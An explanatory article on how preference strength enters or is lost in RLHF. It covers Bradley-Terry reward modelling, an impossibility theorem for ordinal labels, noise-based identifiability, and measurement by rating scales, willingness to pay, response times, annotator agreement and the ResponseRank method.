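# Preference Strength in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback

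## What is preference strength, and where does it enter training?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour, for tasks where nobody can write down a formula for success. With language models, a person usually reads a prompt (the text a user sends) and two responses to it, then picks the better response. Preference strength is how much better the person judges that response to be. They may find it slightly clearer than the other, or they may think the other is dangerous. Most training data record both judgements in the same way, as one win for the preferred response.

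Ordinal feedback gives only the order of two responses. Cardinal feedback also gives the size of the difference, on a scale where a difference of four counts for twice as much as a difference of two. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) defines preference strength in cardinal terms, as the difference in utility between two items, where utility is a number for how good an item is to the person. The paper gives the example of someone who chooses apples over oranges and bananas over grapes. These choices do not show which preference is stronger. Knowing the strengths would make it possible to infer preferences between items that were never compared. If a person strongly prefers A to C but only weakly prefers A to B, then they prefer B to C. Strength also matters for gambles. A ranking of outcomes is not enough to decide whether to take an action that usually turns out well but occasionally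 ends in catastrophe, because the decision depends on how bad the catastrophe is.

### From comparisons to a trained policy

RLHF starts from a language model that can already follow instructions. Researchers call the model being trained the *policy*, because it defines a probability distribution over responses to any prompt. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) describes three repeatable stages for language models: collect comparisons, fit a reward model to them, and train the policy against the reward model.

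In a project at OpenAI, hired labellers read Reddit posts and chose the better summary from each pair. Some summaries came from the current policy, others from earlier models or the posts' writers. The team released 64,832 of these comparisons. Lambert (2026) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that both responses in a comparison may be wrong, since the chosen one need only be better than the other.

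Older systems used something close to numerical scores instead of comparisons. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes early methods that learned directly from rewards given by a human trainer, and traces modern RLHF to work from 2011 that replaced those numbers with qualitative judgements. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) then used comparisons at a much larger scale in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, training simulated robots and Atari players on people's choices between video clips one to two seconds long. They chose comparisons mainly because they found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores.

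They reported this from experience and did not measure it. Using computer-generated feedback, they did test whether a reward predictor learns better from comparisons or from each clip's true total reward. Comparisons worked much better on the robotics tasks, probably because the true rewards varied so widely in scale that they were hard to predict. On the Atari games, where the team had clipped the rewards to little more than their sign, neither method was consistently better. They added that clipping would not have suited the robotics tasks, where the relative size of rewards matters for learning. The early case for comparisons therefore rested on ease and consistency, not on any finding that magnitudes are unimportant.

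The next stage fits the reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score. Engineers usually build it from a language model by adding a small output layer. To connect scores with human choices they rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the probability of preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

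Here x is the prompt, r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The difference r(x, A) − r(x, B) is the reward gap. Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices people actually made become as probable as possible, which means minimising this loss for each comparison:

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

A gap of zero gives the observed choice a 50% chance and a loss of 0.69. At a gap of 2 the chance is 88% and the loss is 0.13, and at a gap of 5 the chance is 99.3% and the loss is 0.007. Both depend only on the gap, so adding ten points to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change them.

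The formula also has no term for how strongly the person felt. On any one comparison, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two rewards widens, whether the losing response contained a typo or recommended a lethal dose. Contradictory labels on similar pairs, the limits of the model, and the decision when to stop training (most commonly after one pass through the data, according to Lambert) limit the gap. A large gap may therefore mean only that the winning feature was easy to recognise.

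In the last stage the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Left alone, this process would drift towards odd text that the reward model happens to overrate. The standard objective therefore includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In words, it is expected reward minus beta times KL:

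maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The policy is π, the starting model is π₀, and y is a response sampled from the policy for prompt x. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average over such responses of log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)], which measures how much more probable each response is under the policy than under the starting model. The KL coefficient β sets how much reward is subtracted per unit of KL. Stiennon and colleagues used β = 0.05 for their final policies, so a summary that had become twenty times as likely lost 0.05 × log 20, or about 0.15 units of reward.

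### A medical error against two matters of style

Expected reward is an average over prompts, so it treats scores as cardinal, and a gain of 3 on one prompt outweighs a gain of 1 on each of two others. But the comparisons behind those scores were ordinal, recording which response was preferred but not by how much. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) show what can go wrong by comparing two versions of a model on three prompts. One version fixes a dangerous medical error on one prompt, while the other improves spelling and style on the other two.

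| Prompt | Better version | Worth of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Medical question | Medical fix | 100 |
| First style prompt | Style fix | 0.2 |
| Second style prompt | Style fix | 0.2 |

The style version wins two of the three comparisons, but the medical version has the higher total value, 100 to 0.4. Suppose a reward model has learned from wins alone and gives all three differences the same gap of 3. The style version then has the higher expected reward, 6 to 3 before averaging, so an optimiser that works correctly would choose it.

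A developer would want all three improvements, and often a policy can have them all. They conflict only when something forces a choice, such as the KL penalty or the model's limited capacity. Whitfill and Slocum offer some evidence that such conflicts occur. They followed 100 validation examples during a run of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, and for 27% of the prompts the loss was higher than at the start. A higher loss on a comparison does not necessarily mean a worse answer for a user, so the figure shows that training trades examples against one another but not how much harm this does. The paper's larger claim is about what the data can reveal in principle. It offers a proof that no method using only ordinal data can always find the preferred version.

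### Confidence, agreement and repeated choices

Preference strength is different from an annotator's confidence, which is how sure they are about which response is better. Confidence is easier to collect and is the usual candidate for a proxy, but a person can be certain that the response without the typo is better and hardly care. A layperson comparing two drug regimens may also believe that one of them is dangerous without having any idea which.

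Stiennon and colleagues asked their labellers to give a confidence value with each comparison. For each labeller, they estimated the value above which the labels would match the researchers' own choices 80% of the time. This procedure ties confidence to ordering the pair correctly, not to the size of the difference. Less confident labels improved the reward model less than confident ones did, but leaving them out made it worse.

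Agreement among annotators is a more plausible measure of preference strength, since people disagree more when two responses are close. In the same project, researchers agreed with one another about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs, which were two summaries from the same policy, and about 80% of the time on the easiest, which paired a model's summary with a human-written one. However, annotators may all agree about a minor difference, such as a typo, and they may split evenly because two groups hold strong, opposite views, for instance about how blunt a response should be.

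Kaufmann and colleagues compared signals of preference strength on MultiPref, a dataset with four annotations for each pair of responses. Their ResponseRank method trains a reward model to reproduce a ranking of comparisons from strongest to weakest. With annotator agreement as the signal, it scored 3.0 percentage points higher than ordinary Bradley-Terry training on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. With the annotators' own statements of a "slight" or "clear" preference, it scored 0.6 points higher, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Agreement also marks which labels are reliable, and a reward model that relies more on those labels should improve even if it learns nothing about preference strength, so the larger gain doesn't establish that agreement measures strength better than people's own reports do. Kaufmann and colleagues also suspect that the stated labels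 were noisy and unevenly split between the two categories, which limited the rankings they could build.

Preference strength also differs from the probability that a person would make the same choice again. This probability is the quantity most easily mistaken for strength, because it is what the Bradley-Terry formula describes. Whitfill and Slocum point out that people will pick a response without an obvious spelling mistake over the same response with the mistake nearly 100% of the time. People will also pick accurate health information over dangerous advice nearly 100% of the time, though the stakes are much higher.

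Human error also limits the win rate. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, however large the difference between clips, so in their model the better clip never wins more than 95% of comparisons. Most datasets don't have enough labels to measure a win rate for each pair. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, usually collected one label per comparison so they could cover as many comparisons as possible.

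### Where strength enters and where it disappears

Preference strength is first lost in the label, and this loss is often avoidable. Many annotation screens offer more than two options, for example a five-point scale from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Lambert reports that the most common practice is to reduce such answers to a chosen and a rejected response before training. The medical fix and the style fixes then enter the dataset as three records with identical labels.

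If the labels record preference strength, the loss still has to use it. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin from the reward gap inside the Bradley-Terry loss, with a larger margin for stronger preferences. The reward model therefore had to separate those pairs further before the loss became small. Meta dropped the term for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements at scale, and according to Lambert, no such modification has become standard.

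Policy training can erase the gaps between rewards even when the reward model has learned them correctly. Most algorithms subtract a baseline, a reference level for the prompt, from each reward and multiply the update by the result, called the advantage. This subtraction preserves the gap between two responses to the same prompt. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) and similar methods then divide by the standard deviation of the rewards for that prompt. If two responses to the medical prompt have rewards of 100 and 0, and two responses to a style prompt have rewards of 0.2 and 0, the first gap is 500 times as large as the second, but after this group normalisation both pairs have advantages of +1 and −1.

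The reward scale also matters, though some adjustments to it are harmless. Stiennon and colleagues shifted all scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero, which leaves every gap unchanged. Christiano and colleagues normalised rewards to a constant standard deviation. If this rescaling is applied to all prompts at once, it preserves the ratio between the medical gap and the style gaps but changes the size of both relative to the KL penalty. Dividing every reward by ten, for example, has the same effect on the objective as multiplying β by ten. A cap on rewards changes the ratios themselves. If rewards on these prompts were capped at 1, six style fixes would outweigh the medical one, whereas without the cap it would take more than five hundred.

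## Can yes-or-no comparisons show how strong a preference is?

A single yes-or-no answer shows only the direction of a preference. Many answers to the same question can show more, because people tend to be less consistent when two responses are close. The Bradley-Terry model turns that inconsistency into a measurement. If people choose response A over response B a fraction p of the time, solving the model's formula for the reward gap gives the logarithm of the odds:

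r(x, A) − r(x, B) = log[p / (1 − p)]

A win rate of 73% means odds of about 2.7 to 1, and the logarithm of 2.7 is 1.

| Win rate of A over B | Reward gap | Expected losses for A in 1,000 judgements |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 500 |
| 73% | 1.0 | 270 |
| 88% | 2.0 | 120 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 1 |
| 99.99% | 9.2 | 0.1 |

Gaps on this scale add up. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, each gap is 1, so the gap between A and C is 2 and A should beat C 88% of the time. A single score has no meaning on its own, because comparisons determine the scores only up to an added constant, as *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) explains.

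Large gaps are much harder to measure than small ones. After 100 judgements of one pair, the standard error of the gap is about 0.2 if the win rate is 73%, but about 1.0 if it is 99%. Measuring the stronger preference as precisely as the weaker one would take roughly 20 times as many judgements.

### When annotators judge each pair once

Whitfill and Slocum object that there is no choice frequency to recover when each pair is judged only once, as is usually the case. Under the training loss, each win pushes the gap up with a force of 1 − σ(gap), and each loss pushes it down with a force of σ(gap). With 73 wins and 27 losses, the forces balance at a gap of 1. With one win and no losses, there is only the upward force. It shrinks from 0.5 at a gap of zero to 0.007 at a gap of 5 but never reaches zero, so no finite gap minimizes the loss.

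A reward model partly avoids this problem because it computes scores from features that many responses share, rather than keeping a separate score for each response. Suppose 100 prompts each have one pair of responses that differ only in whether they cite a source, and people choose the version with the citation on 73 prompts. A reward model with a single weight for citations will learn a score gap of about 1, even though people judged each pair only once. If people choose the version with the citation all 100 times, the weight again grows without limit, so sharing features helps least when people's choices are most consistent.

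Pooling also produces the same single weight in two different situations. People may have a weak liking for citations on every prompt, or they may strongly want them on 73 of 100 prompts and strongly object to them on the other 27. A more flexible reward model could separate the two kinds of prompt, but only if it can detect what distinguishes them.

Kaufmann and colleagues tested how well models learn preference strength from simulated choices between items whose true utilities were known. They measured the correlation between true and predicted sizes of utility differences, where 0 means the model has learned nothing about size and 1 is ideal. Ordinary Bradley-Terry training scored well above 0 across their datasets, including one with no noise in the choices. Yes-or-no labels can therefore carry some information about strength, because the smoothness of the learned function helps supply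 what individual labels leave out. ResponseRank, which also received simulated response times, matched the Bradley-Terry results with 61–83% of the data. The simulation was easier than language-model training, though, because its items all came from one population, whereas people who compare chatbot responses almost always compare answers to the same prompt.

How much a reward model can learn about one prompt from comparisons on others depends on which comparisons the dataset contains. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) use "connectivity" to mean, roughly, how well the training comparisons cover the differences that matter at test time. They trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of several datasets and tested them on UltraFeedback, a broad collection of instruction-following responses. The model trained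 on HH-RLHF, where many comparisons concern safety, gave a larger average reward gap than the one trained on SHP (10.8 against 8.8). But it ordered fewer test pairs correctly (74.0% against 78.4%), and its connectivity was less than a quarter as high. The test labels came from another reward model and showed only which response was preferred, so the experiment did not measure preference strength. It does show that a reward model can produce large gaps without having learned much about the prompts it is tested on.

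### Whitfill and Slocum's impossibility theorem

More data would ease all of these difficulties, but Whitfill and Slocum argue that no amount is enough if the labels record only which response is preferred. They assume that a developer's preferences over whole models are complete, transitive, continuous and independent. Independence means that if the developer prefers one model to another, mixing the same third model into both in equal proportion doesn't change that preference. Under these conditions, there is a reward function whose expected value, summed over prompts, ranks models as the developer does.

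A model is feasible if training could reach it. According to the theorem, no algorithm that receives only ordinal comparisons of responses and the set of feasible models can return the most preferred feasible model for every feasible set and every possible preference.

The proof is by contradiction, illustrated here with two developers. Suppose the algorithm exists and only two models are feasible. One corrects a medical error on one prompt, and the other improves the style on a different prompt. A health service values the medical correction at 100 and the better style at 0.2, while a copy-editing firm values them at 0.2 and 100. Both prefer the accurate medical answer to the inaccurate one and the better style to the worse, so their labels are identical however many pairs they judge. The algorithm must therefore return the same model to both. It fails for the copy-editing firm if that is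 the medical model and for the health service if it is the style model, which contradicts the assumption.

The argument is valid, but it only rules out an algorithm that is always right. An algorithm that starts from sensible assumptions about what matters could still be right most of the time. The argument also depends on a forced trade-off between the two prompts. If one model were better on both, ordinal labels would be enough to find it. The theorem does cover methods that adjust training for preference strength but estimate that strength with a reward model fitted to ordinal labels, because these methods add no new information about the developer.

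The proof's most important assumption is that labels contain no noise, meaning that each label matches the developer's preference. If annotators sometimes made mistakes, but fewer when more was at stake, the health service's annotators would almost never mislabel the medical pair but would often mislabel the style pair. The copy-editing firm's annotators would show the opposite pattern. The two datasets would then differ, and the proof would no longer apply.

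A companion result in the same paper specifies how much an algorithm needs to know. Two reward functions r and r′ give the same preferences over models exactly when

r′(x, y) = a · r(x, y) + b(x), with a > 0

The constant b(x) may differ from prompt to prompt, because it raises the reward of every response to a prompt equally and so adds the same total whichever model is chosen. The factor a must be the same for every prompt. Doubling all rewards doesn't change which model is best, as long as the set of feasible models stays fixed. But multiplying only the rewards on style prompts by 1,000 would make the style improvement worth 200 to the health service, more than the medical correction.

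Comparisons within a prompt can't determine b(x), and the result shows that they don't have to. But they must give the correct relative size of gaps on different prompts.

### A spelling fix and a medical correction

Whitfill and Slocum's second argument is about noisy choices. If a spelling fix and a medical correction both win nearly 100% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model treats them as equally important.

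Two win rates of "nearly 100%" can still imply different preference strengths under the model. The spelling fix might win 99% of the time and the medical correction 99.99%, which gives gaps of 4.6 and 9.2, so the medical correction would count for twice as much. In principle this answers the objection, but the win rates it requires are hard to believe. If the medical correction is worth 500 times as much as the spelling fix, its gap should be about 2,300, and people would have to choose wrongly less than once in 10^900 judgements. Random slips also limit the gap by limiting the win rate. If annotators slip once in 200 judgements whatever the stakes, no gap inferred from win rates can rise above 5.3, because larger differences in importance don't raise the win rate any further.

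The argument is a thought experiment, since Whitfill and Slocum did not measure repeated choices on such pairs. Their empirical evidence is a dataset of how much people said they would pay for better responses. The amounts cluster more tightly around the centre than a logistic distribution would, which they count as evidence against Bradley-Terry. But the logistic curve in the model describes how answers vary when people face the same pair repeatedly. It does not restrict how gaps vary from one pair to another, so the clustering is not evidence against the model.

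They also found that a model trained on the stated amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained on wins alone. This is better evidence that ordinary training misses some information about preference strength, but it can't show that choice frequencies lack that information, because the training data did not include frequencies for individual pairs.

### When win rates do reveal strength

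The best reply to Whitfill and Slocum is that their theorem is correct but its assumption of noise-free labels is wrong. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows that comparisons with Boltzmann noise, which for two options is the logistic noise of the Bradley-Terry model, reveal cardinal information about the reward, while noiseless comparisons reveal only ordinal information. Human error therefore makes it possible to measure preference strength, but the paper adds that many other kinds of noise don't allow this. For example, if annotators erred on 5% of all pairs, however strong the preference, a Bradley-Terry model would infer a reward gap of 2.9 for every pair.

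Even if the noise is logistic, it must have the same scale for every prompt for win rates to show how preferences compare in strength. Suppose the chance of choosing A is σ(d/τ), where d is the true difference in utility and τ measures how noisy people's judgements are on that kind of prompt. We can then recover only d/τ from win rates. If τ is the same for every prompt, this rescales all the differences equally and preserves their relative sizes. But if laypeople find medical advice hard to judge, τ might be 50 for a medical difference of 100, so d/τ is 2 and the win rate is 88%. For a spelling difference of 0.2 with τ at 0.04, d/τ is 5 and the win rate is 99.3%. The Bradley-Terry model fits both win rates perfectly but scores the spelling difference as two and a half times as large as the medical one.

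Pukdee and colleagues further clarify the difference between fitting choices and measuring value. They prove that, given enough data and a sufficiently flexible reward model, Bradley-Terry training recovers the true choice probabilities whenever some set of scores can represent them. Otherwise, it converges to the closest approximation that scores can represent. In a simulation with 131,072 comparisons, the average error in predicted win rates was 2.8 percentage points when the data fitted the model and 6.6 points when they did not.

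The Bradley-Terry model is guaranteed to fit if winners and losers are drawn independently from a good pool and a bad pool of responses. A response's score is then the logarithm of how much more common it is in the good pool than in the bad one. Suppose spelling mistakes appear in 1% of good responses and 50% of bad ones. If that is the only feature the reward model scores, the gap between a response without a mistake and one with a mistake is 4.6. Dangerous dosages that appeared at the same rates would get the same gap, because it measures how well a feature separates the pools, not how important anyone thinks the feature is. Pukdee and colleagues also warn that the model may fit poorly when the winner is an edited version of the loser, as it usually is when the difference is a spelling fix.

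Features that recur across comparisons can also reveal how strong a preference is, even without noise in annotators' choices. Suppose annotators compare an accurate medical answer containing spelling mistakes with a dangerous answer that is perfectly spelled. If they choose the accurate answer, accuracy matters more to them than spelling on that prompt. Varying the number of mistakes would show how many it takes to reverse their choice, which measures the value of accuracy relative to spelling. A reward model that gives each feature the same value on every prompt can apply this relative value to prompts where the answers differ in only one of the two features.

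The theorem and the reply don't contradict each other, because the theorem allows a developer to value the same feature differently on every prompt, while the reply rules out most of those preferences. Ruling them out seems reasonable for spelling but less so for humour, which people may welcome in a birthday message and resent in a diagnosis. The reply also requires comparisons that connect different subjects. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that if annotators compare poems only with poems and code only with code, the data give no basis for comparing utilities across the two.

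Each side therefore relies on an assumption about people. Whitfill and Slocum's theorem applies only if labels show nothing more than which response a person prefers, and the developer's weights could be anything. Their second argument works only if people are as consistent about trivial differences as about serious ones. The reply based on frequencies works only if errors follow the assumed curve and, as the stakes rise, become rarer at the same rate on every kind of prompt. The reply based on features works only if a feature's value carries over from one prompt to another.

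The first of these premises is too strong as a description of real labels, since annotators do disagree more about close pairs. But errors also have other causes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, lists ambiguity, fatigue, task instructions, expertise and disagreement about values. It recommends treating the Bradley-Terry model as a local approximation. On that reading, win rates are a usable guide to strength among similar, moderately close responses, but a poor guide to how much more a medical error matters than a misspelling.

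### Small errors in strong preferences

Strong preferences cause a further problem even if the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) studies how a change in one preference alters a model's predictions about others. Because the gaps between scores add up, the win rates of A against B and B against C determine the win rate of A against C.

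Suppose A and C each beat B 99% of the time. Both have a gap of 4.6 over B, so the gap between them is zero and A should beat C 50% of the time. If A's win rate over B rises to 99.9%, its gap over B becomes 6.9, its gap over C becomes 2.3, and A should beat C about 91% of the time. An increase of 0.9 percentage points in A's win rate over B has raised its predicted win rate over C by 41 points. If A and C each beat B 70% of the time, the same 0.9-point increase would raise the prediction by only about 1 point.

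This happens because the logistic curve flattens as probabilities approach 0 or 1, so a tiny change in probability there corresponds to a large change in the score difference. Xu and Kankanhalli prove that any smooth model can become arbitrarily sensitive to such changes if its win rate depends only on the score difference and rises from 0 to 1 as that difference grows.

This sensitivity arises only when two large gaps nearly cancel, however, as when A and C both far outperform B. If A strongly beats B and B strongly beats C, the prediction for A against C stays close to 100%. Under the paper's formula, if the two known win rates were equally likely to take any value, the prediction would change more than twice as fast as one of them in about 7% of cases, and more than ten times as fast in about 0.3%. Preference data are unlikely to be spread so evenly, and training on single labels pushes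 consistently won pairs towards the extremes, where the sensitivity is greatest.

Xu and Kankanhalli looked for the same effect in a language model by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on invented preferences among dogs, cats and birds. In the training examples, one animal beat a second in 99% of their comparisons, and the second beat the third in anywhere from 0 to 100% of theirs, varied in steps of five points. No example compared the first with the third. The Bradley-Terry formula predicts that the first will beat the third 0% of the time if the second never beats the third, but 84% of the time if the second beats the third in 5% of comparisons. The trained models showed abrupt shifts from almost never choosing one animal to almost always choosing it. Some shifts came at points where the theory does not predict them, which Xu and Kankanhalli tentatively attribute to the model's existing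 biases and to difficulties in optimisation. The experiment therefore supports the general worry about fragile predictions better than it supports the exact formula.

They conclude that developers face a trade-off between representing very strong preferences and keeping predictions about other pairs stable. Developers might weaken the extreme preferences in a general-purpose model, but keep them and accept the instability in a model meant only to suppress unsafe behaviour in a narrow field. Asking annotators to rank three or more responses at once also reduces the sensitivity by the researchers' measure, but makes the data more expensive to collect.

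## How can preference strength be measured?

Researchers can measure preference strength without inferring it from wins and losses. They can ask annotators how much better one response is than the other, or record something that tends to vary with strength, such as the time an annotator takes to choose. Either way, the measurements must be comparable between prompts. Researchers should be able to tell from them that correcting a medical error matters more than fixing a spelling mistake, and ideally how many times more.

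### Graded scales

The simplest method is to give annotators a few options for how much better one response is than the other. NVIDIA did this for the dataset described in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin et al., 2024). Annotators read a prompt and two responses, and rated each response on a five-point scale for helpfulness and four other qualities. They then judged one response "slightly better", "better" or "much better" than the other and explained why. The researchers coded these answers from −3 (Response 1 is much better) to 3 (Response 2 is much better). They left out zero because they wanted annotators to look closely at small differences instead of declaring a tie. Annotators could still reject both responses as invalid.

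Using these codes as quantities assumes that "much better" means three times as much as "slightly better", which the words don't establish. Whitfill and Slocum similarly object that the ratio between two points on a rating scale has no clear meaning. The scale also has a maximum, so even if a medical correction is worth 500 times as much as a spelling fix, an annotator can give it at most three times the score.

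Three to five annotators judged most pairs, so Wang and colleagues could measure agreement between annotators using weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Each disagreement is weighted by the squared distance between the two labels, so −3 against 3 counts much more than −1 against 1. The raw labels had a kappa of 0.489, which is usually considered moderate.

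For each pair of responses, the researchers then kept the three labels closest to one another and dropped the pair if those labels still spanned more than two points. This removed 10% of the pairs and raised kappa to 0.843. They also dropped pairs whose average label rounded to zero, such as one with labels of −1, −1 and 1. These made up 22% of the sample, and without them kappa was 0.878.

Part of this rise comes from the filtering itself, because removing the labels that disagree most raises agreement among the rest, whether or not the removed labels were mistakes. If three annotators picked among the six options at random, the filters would keep only the quarter of pairs on which all three favoured the same response. Kappa on those pairs would be 0.77 or 0.86, depending on whether the step from −1 to 1 counts as one point or two. With five annotators choosing at random, the limit on the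 span would remove nothing, because at least three of the five must favour the same response.

The raw kappa shows that the real annotators agreed much more than they would by chance. It is also a better guide than 0.878 to how closely a new annotator would match an existing label. But annotators can have a high kappa without agreeing about strength. Three annotators would also score 0.77 or 0.86 if they always agreed on the winner but chose at random between "slightly better", "better" and "much better".

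The graded answers matched the helpfulness ratings closely, with a correlation of 0.90 between the preference score and the difference in helpfulness. This is weaker support than it seems, because the annotators rated both responses just before comparing them and probably tried to be consistent. The comparison did add some detail, since 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings still showed a consistent preference. Annotators also preferred the second response slightly more often than the first (41.6% against 36.5%). Stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or annotators may have favoured whatever they read last.

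A finer scale doesn't guarantee a better measure of strength. In *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cao, Wong and Lin (2020) proposed having people compare clips of simulated robots by giving any number from 0 to 1, with 0.5 meaning no difference. They reported higher rewards than with fixed choices of left, right or equal. But their algorithm for simulating these answers uses the reward of the winning clip, not the difference between the two clips' rewards. On a reward scale from 0 to 100, a clip with a reward of 90 that beats one with 89 gets a label of 0.95, while a clip with 40 that beats one with 0 gets only 0.70. These labels therefore can't show whether learning from preference strength helps.

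### Willingness to pay

Preference strength can be measured in money, since a sum of money has no fixed ceiling and five dollars is five times as much as one. Whitfill and Slocum used this approach to build CardinalPrefs, a dataset of more than 25,000 judgements on chatbot conversations. Labellers chose the better response and entered the most they would be happy to pay to get it instead of the worse one.

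In one example, a user asked about common data structures, and the losing response was a spreadsheet error message. The recorded value of the better response was 6.34. In another, both responses explained the term "nuclear family" adequately, and the value was 0.13. The first improvement counts for almost 50 times as much as the second, a ratio that a short graded scale can't express. The labellers' anecdotal estimate was that naming an amount made each judgement take 6–10% longer than an ordinary comparison.

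The most a person would pay to get the better of two responses measures the strength of their preference only if every dollar is worth the same to them. In that case, the payment equals the difference in value between the responses, in dollars. Suppose instead that a person has $100 and values money by its logarithm, so that each dollar spent takes away more utility than the last. For improvements worth 0.1, 1 and 10 units of utility, they would pay at most $9.52, $63.21 and just under $100. A hundredfold difference in preference strength becomes roughly a tenfold difference in payment. The distortion is small when the payments are a small share of the person's money, and it is greatest for the strongest preferences.

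The payments were also hypothetical. Whitfill and Slocum cite a 2005 meta-analysis to support their view that real and hypothetical amounts usually don't differ greatly. If every labeller tripled every amount, the same model would still be best, because all rewards would be multiplied by the same factor. But exaggerating more on some subjects than on others could change which model appears best. For example, labellers might overstate what they would pay for a safer answer because they don't actually have to pay. They were also pricing answers to other people's questions, and someone who isn't taking a drug may have little idea what knowing the correct dose is worth to someone who is.

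The dataset also has practical weaknesses. It combines amounts of money with values that some labellers gave relative to a reference improvement worth 1. Only five people supplied the labels, with one person judging each training pair. On a small set that several of them judged, they agreed about 67% of the time, but this figure doesn't measure how closely their amounts matched.

The main check on label quality was the 56% reduction in squared error, described earlier, from training on the stated amounts instead of on wins alone. However, the held-out labels were also stated amounts, so if labellers consistently overvalued long answers, a model that learned to do the same would score better on the test.

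In another experiment, Whitfill and Slocum tested the amounts against labellers' choices between whole models. For each of three prompts, labellers chose the response they preferred and gave an amount for how strongly they preferred it. They also chose between two models that differed only in their responses to those prompts. An algorithm that used the amounts favoured the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for one that used only the wins. In the 48 cases where the algorithms disagreed, the one using amounts was right 44 times and the other 16 times, with ties counted as correct for both.

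This is the strongest evidence that the amounts measure something useful, because it involves the trade-off between prompts that can't be resolved with ordinal labels. But the size of the advantage is less certain because the researchers had piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded this one after it gave promising results. With only three prompts, labellers could also have added up their own amounts before choosing a model.

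### Response time

People tend to decide faster when one option is much better than the other. The drift-diffusion model, a standard model of choice in psychology, explains this by treating a decision as a running total of noisy evidence. The total starts at zero and drifts towards the better option, and the person chooses when it reaches an upper or lower threshold. A larger difference in utility makes the drift faster, so the total tends to reach a threshold sooner.

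If the drift is v, the thresholds are at a and −a, and s is the size of the noise, the model gives:

P(better option chosen) = σ(2av / s²)

average decision time = (a / v) · tanh(av / s²)

The formula for choices has the same logistic form as the Bradley-Terry model. The formula for time adds information when choices have become almost certain. With a and s set to 1 and the drift equal to the utility difference, the predictions are:

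| Utility difference | Chance of choosing the better option | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |
| 8 | 99.99999% | 0.125 |

Doubling the difference from 4 to 8 prevents only about three mistakes in 10,000 choices, too few for a normal dataset to detect, but it halves the decision time. In principle, response times could therefore distinguish a serious medical error from a typo even when nobody chooses the wrong response. Annotation software can also record them without asking the annotator anything.

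The recorded time includes much more than the decision. If an annotator spends two minutes reading and two seconds deciding, a small change in reading speed will hide any change in decision time. Annotators also differ in how cautious they are, and they become tired or more practised as they work. Kaufmann and colleagues note that people sometimes take longer over options they value highly when those options conflict, which reverses the usual pattern.

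Response times were a very weak signal of preference strength in MultiPref, the dataset with four annotations per pair. Kaufmann and colleagues had no direct measure of strength, so they compared response times with how far the annotators agreed. Faster answers should go with higher agreement, and a perfect relationship would give a correlation near −1. The typical correlation for a single annotator was −0.08. Response time correlated much more strongly with text length, at 0.47. The recorded times also included the time annotators spent stating the strength of their preference, judging separate qualities and justifying their answers. Response times might be more informative in a simpler task where annotators choose quickly between two short texts.

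### Agreement among annotators

Measuring preference strength by agreement requires several people to judge the same pair, but each person only has to make an ordinary comparison. Agreement can be misleading because, as the typo example showed, everyone may agree about a trivial difference.

The agreement score that Kaufmann and colleagues used partly corrects for this by including the preference strength annotators reported. A "clear" preference counts as 1, a "slight" preference as 0.5, and a tie as 0, with opposite signs for the two responses. The score is the absolute value of the average. Four clear preferences for the same response give 1, four slight ones give 0.5, and two clear preferences on each side give 0. Three clear preferences against one also give 0.5, so a score of 0.5 can mean either a mild preference that everyone shares or a strong one that a single annotator rejects.

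The score combines votes with stated strength and draws on four annotators, while the test of stated strength used only one annotator's answers. The results for agreement are therefore not evidence that counting votes works better than asking people how strong their preferences are.

### ResponseRank: learning from ranked comparisons

None of these signals comes in units of utility. ResponseRank, the training method that Kaufmann and colleagues propose, avoids choosing a conversion formula by using only the order of the signals, and only where that order is likely to be meaningful. It works in four steps:

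1. Put judgements with comparable signals into groups. For response times, a group might contain judgements by one annotator, so that a slow reader's times are never compared with a fast reader's.
2. Rank the comparisons in each group from strongest to weakest, for example from the fastest answer to the slowest.
3. Add an artificial item with a fixed score of 0, the anchor, at the bottom of the ranking.
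4. Train the reward model so that its reward gaps reproduce this ranking. Each gap is the winner's score minus the loser's score.

The model uses the anchor to learn which response won. Every comparison ranks above the anchor, so every gap should be greater than 0. The model uses the rest of the ranking to learn which gaps should be larger. A ranking of differences can reveal their relative size because, with enough items, it shows which item lies midway between two others.

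The loss comes from the Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices, first of the top item from the whole list, then of the next item from those remaining, and so on. At each step, the chance of picking an item with score s is e^s divided by the sum of the exponentiated scores of all remaining items, including that one. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the complete ranking.

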